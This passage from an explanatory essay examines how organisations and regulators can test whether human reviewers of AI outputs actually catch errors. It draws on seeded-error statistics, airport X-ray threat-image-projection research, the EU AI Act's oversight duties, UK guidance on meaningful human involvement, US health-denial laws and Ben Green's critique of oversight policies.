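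new reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the old reliability and *k* is the new length divided by the old. Cutting the test from 100 items to 20 makes *k* 0.2, and the reliability falls from 0.7 to 0.32. If claims reviewers differed from one another about as much as these screeners did, two-thirds of the variation in their scores on a 20-item test would be noise.

The number of fictional threats needed to measure each screener reliably also grew as hit rates rose, because screeners then differed less from one another. In the last six months of the data, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 fictional threats per screener, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. Most individual scores at that airport had therefore become too imprecise to justify consequences for the screener.

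Giving each reviewer one seeded error can measure a group's performance precisely, but it reveals almost nothing about any one reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, each of the 1,053 testers received one dangerous command as the seeded error. The average refusal rate was 13.6%, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

### Costs, and reviewers who recognise the test

If test claims make up 2% of the 200 claims a reviewer sees each day, the reviewer gets four a day, which take 12 minutes to read properly. The insurer needs five working days to collect 20 results and 25 to collect 100. Someone also has to prepare the test claims and keep them realistic, and the software has to remove each one before it triggers a payment or a letter. The insurer could use old claims that the model got wrong and for which the right answer was later found. Reversing a correct recommendation would take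 less work, but the resulting error may be easier to catch than a real one because the whole file will contradict it.

Reviewers can learn to recognise test items from their appearance. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 TIP images. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags.

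These flaws seem to have made only a small difference to scores. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same images to 83 other screeners in a simulated task. Threats that were badly aligned with the objects around them were easier to detect, but threats that appeared to pass through another object were not measurably easier. They estimated that without alignment flaws, the airport's overall miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

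That estimate doesn't account for screeners' familiarity with the images. Buser and colleagues studied an airport with two image libraries, each holding about 1,000 images, with four views of each object. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images a year. The average screener saw 345 fictional threats every six months, enough to see the typical object more than once a year. Hit rates rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening rather than remembered images. They suggest replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

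This problem becomes more serious as the AI improves. If a model errs once in 365 cases and the organisation plants errors in 2% of the queue, about 88% of the errors a reviewer meets will be planted. She may get better at finding the kinds of errors the organisation plants without getting better at finding the model's own. Buser and colleagues warn of a related danger, that a screener who learns a bag contains no fictional threat may assume it contains no threat at all, so they recommend keeping covert tests. For AI review, blind re-review could serve a similar purpose because it samples the model's real mistakes.

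### The EU AI Act

Legislators increasingly require human review, though few laws mention any of these measures. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in hiring, credit and policing. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Among other things, the people responsible must be able to:

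- understand the system's capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly,
- "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on that output, which the Act calls automation bias,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output,
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the organisation that uses the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months (European Commission,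 *Article 26*). These duties probably do not apply to the household insurer's model, because the insurance entry in Annex III concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover.

Most of Article 14 requires more than a person's presence, but it does not require friction. An overseer must have the knowledge and power to reject an output, but nothing in the text obliges her to form her own judgment before seeing the output, wait or give a reason. A provider could try to meet the awareness duty with a training slide or an on-screen warning. It is unclear whether either would make oversight "effective", since the article does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch.

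The exception is the rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a list. It requires deliberate friction, because nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person would accept 70% of wrong matches and they judge independently, both will accept 49%. If the second simply follows the first, the figure stays at 70%. The word "separately" suggests independent judgments, but the article doesn't explicitly forbid the second person from seeing the first one's answer. The rule also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each person rejects 5% of them, an independent pair will reject almost 10%.

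The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these settings can lead to arrest or deportation.

### Meaningful involvement in British data protection law

European data protection law has long restricted important decisions "based solely on automated processing". That wording does not specify how much a person has to do before a decision stops being solely automated. British legislation from 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The same definition has applied in full to law enforcement since February 2026, according to the statute's text on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018).

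The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explains the phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO says the person should review the decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take into account the data behind the decision. She should do this for every decision, and the organisation should record how she was involved. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. An insurer can still use random checks to measure review, but not as a substitute for it.

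In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO applied this test to recruitment software. Most of the employers it questioned believed that they made the decisions and the software only supported them. In one case study, the software rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every score, but he concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classed the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person had clicked on each one.

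This standard concerns what the reviewer does, so a signature doesn't satisfy it. It doesn't require friction, and an organisation can choose to have no reviewer. Employers may fully automate decisions if they apply other safeguards, such as letting candidates contest the result. An insurer that let its model decide the 600 confident claims on its own would face the same choice, because the ICO lists the denial of insurance among the effects that can make a decision significant.

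### Health insurance denials in American states

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, applies when a health plan seeks to deny a claim or prior authorisation as not medically necessary. According to Knight, a medical director must review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, similarly requires a licensed physician or other competent professional to decide on medical necessity after considering the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

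In Arizona, the duty applies only to denials, so software can still approve claims on its own. Like other one-sided requirements, it will discourage some correct denials as well as wrong ones, which is sensible if legislators consider a wrongful denial worse than a wrongful payment.

A doctor who signs 50 denials in a minute could hardly claim to have reviewed each one individually. A regulator with timing data like Cigna's would have a strong case if the denials counted as medical denials rather than coding corrections. But neither law sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to test their reviewers. If an insurer keeps only names and timestamps, a regulator will struggle to tell independent judgment from routine approval.

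### Green's criticism and the case for testing

Ben Green, who worked on the earlier experiments on pretrial risk scores, doubts that better wording would help. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that people keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can tell good algorithmic advice from bad, which most research suggests they can't. People rely on wrong advice and override correct advice, and explanations don't reliably help.

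His second argument is that ineffective oversight does harm of its own, by reassuring the public that a flawed algorithm is safe to use and by moving the blame from the officials who bought the system to the employee who approved its output. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that employee's position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash (*Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, The Straits Times).

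Green's example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score has to influence sentences to improve them, so there is no reason to use one that may only accompany decisions a judge would have reached anyway.

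He is equally critical of guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that human review isn't meaningful. He argues that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want people to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

The evidence is less uniform than Green's conclusion suggests. The Allegheny County screeners resisted many miscalculated scores, as he acknowledges, and the later meta-analysis found that people working with AI outperformed either alone on tasks where people were better than the AI. Oversight seems to work only in some settings, which is a reason to test it in each.

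A law could make such a test part of the duty. EU rules already do this for airport screening. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum TIP hit rate have to retrain and pass an image test before they resume work. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) proposes something similar for government, including tests of whether officials can still detect a system's failures after long exposure to it. For a claims department, the rule might set maximum rates of overreliance and underreliance on planted cases. An insurer whose reviewers exceeded those limits could no longer present their approval as a safeguard.

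Green would have agencies justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate at all, supply evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before they use it. Testing reviewers can provide the evidence about oversight, but it can't show that the algorithm is appropriate, because an algorithm may violate people's rights even if its overseers catch most of its errors.

Regulators also have little experience with such tests outside fields like aviation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but has to watch people work or plant errors to find out whether they would press it at the right moment. Planted errors require a task with a right answer, such as whether an X-ray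 image contains a gun or whether a pipe burst, which a later invoice may settle. There is no agreed answer for the length of a prison sentence, so a test could show whether judges notice a miscalculated score but not whether they give a sound one the proper weight.
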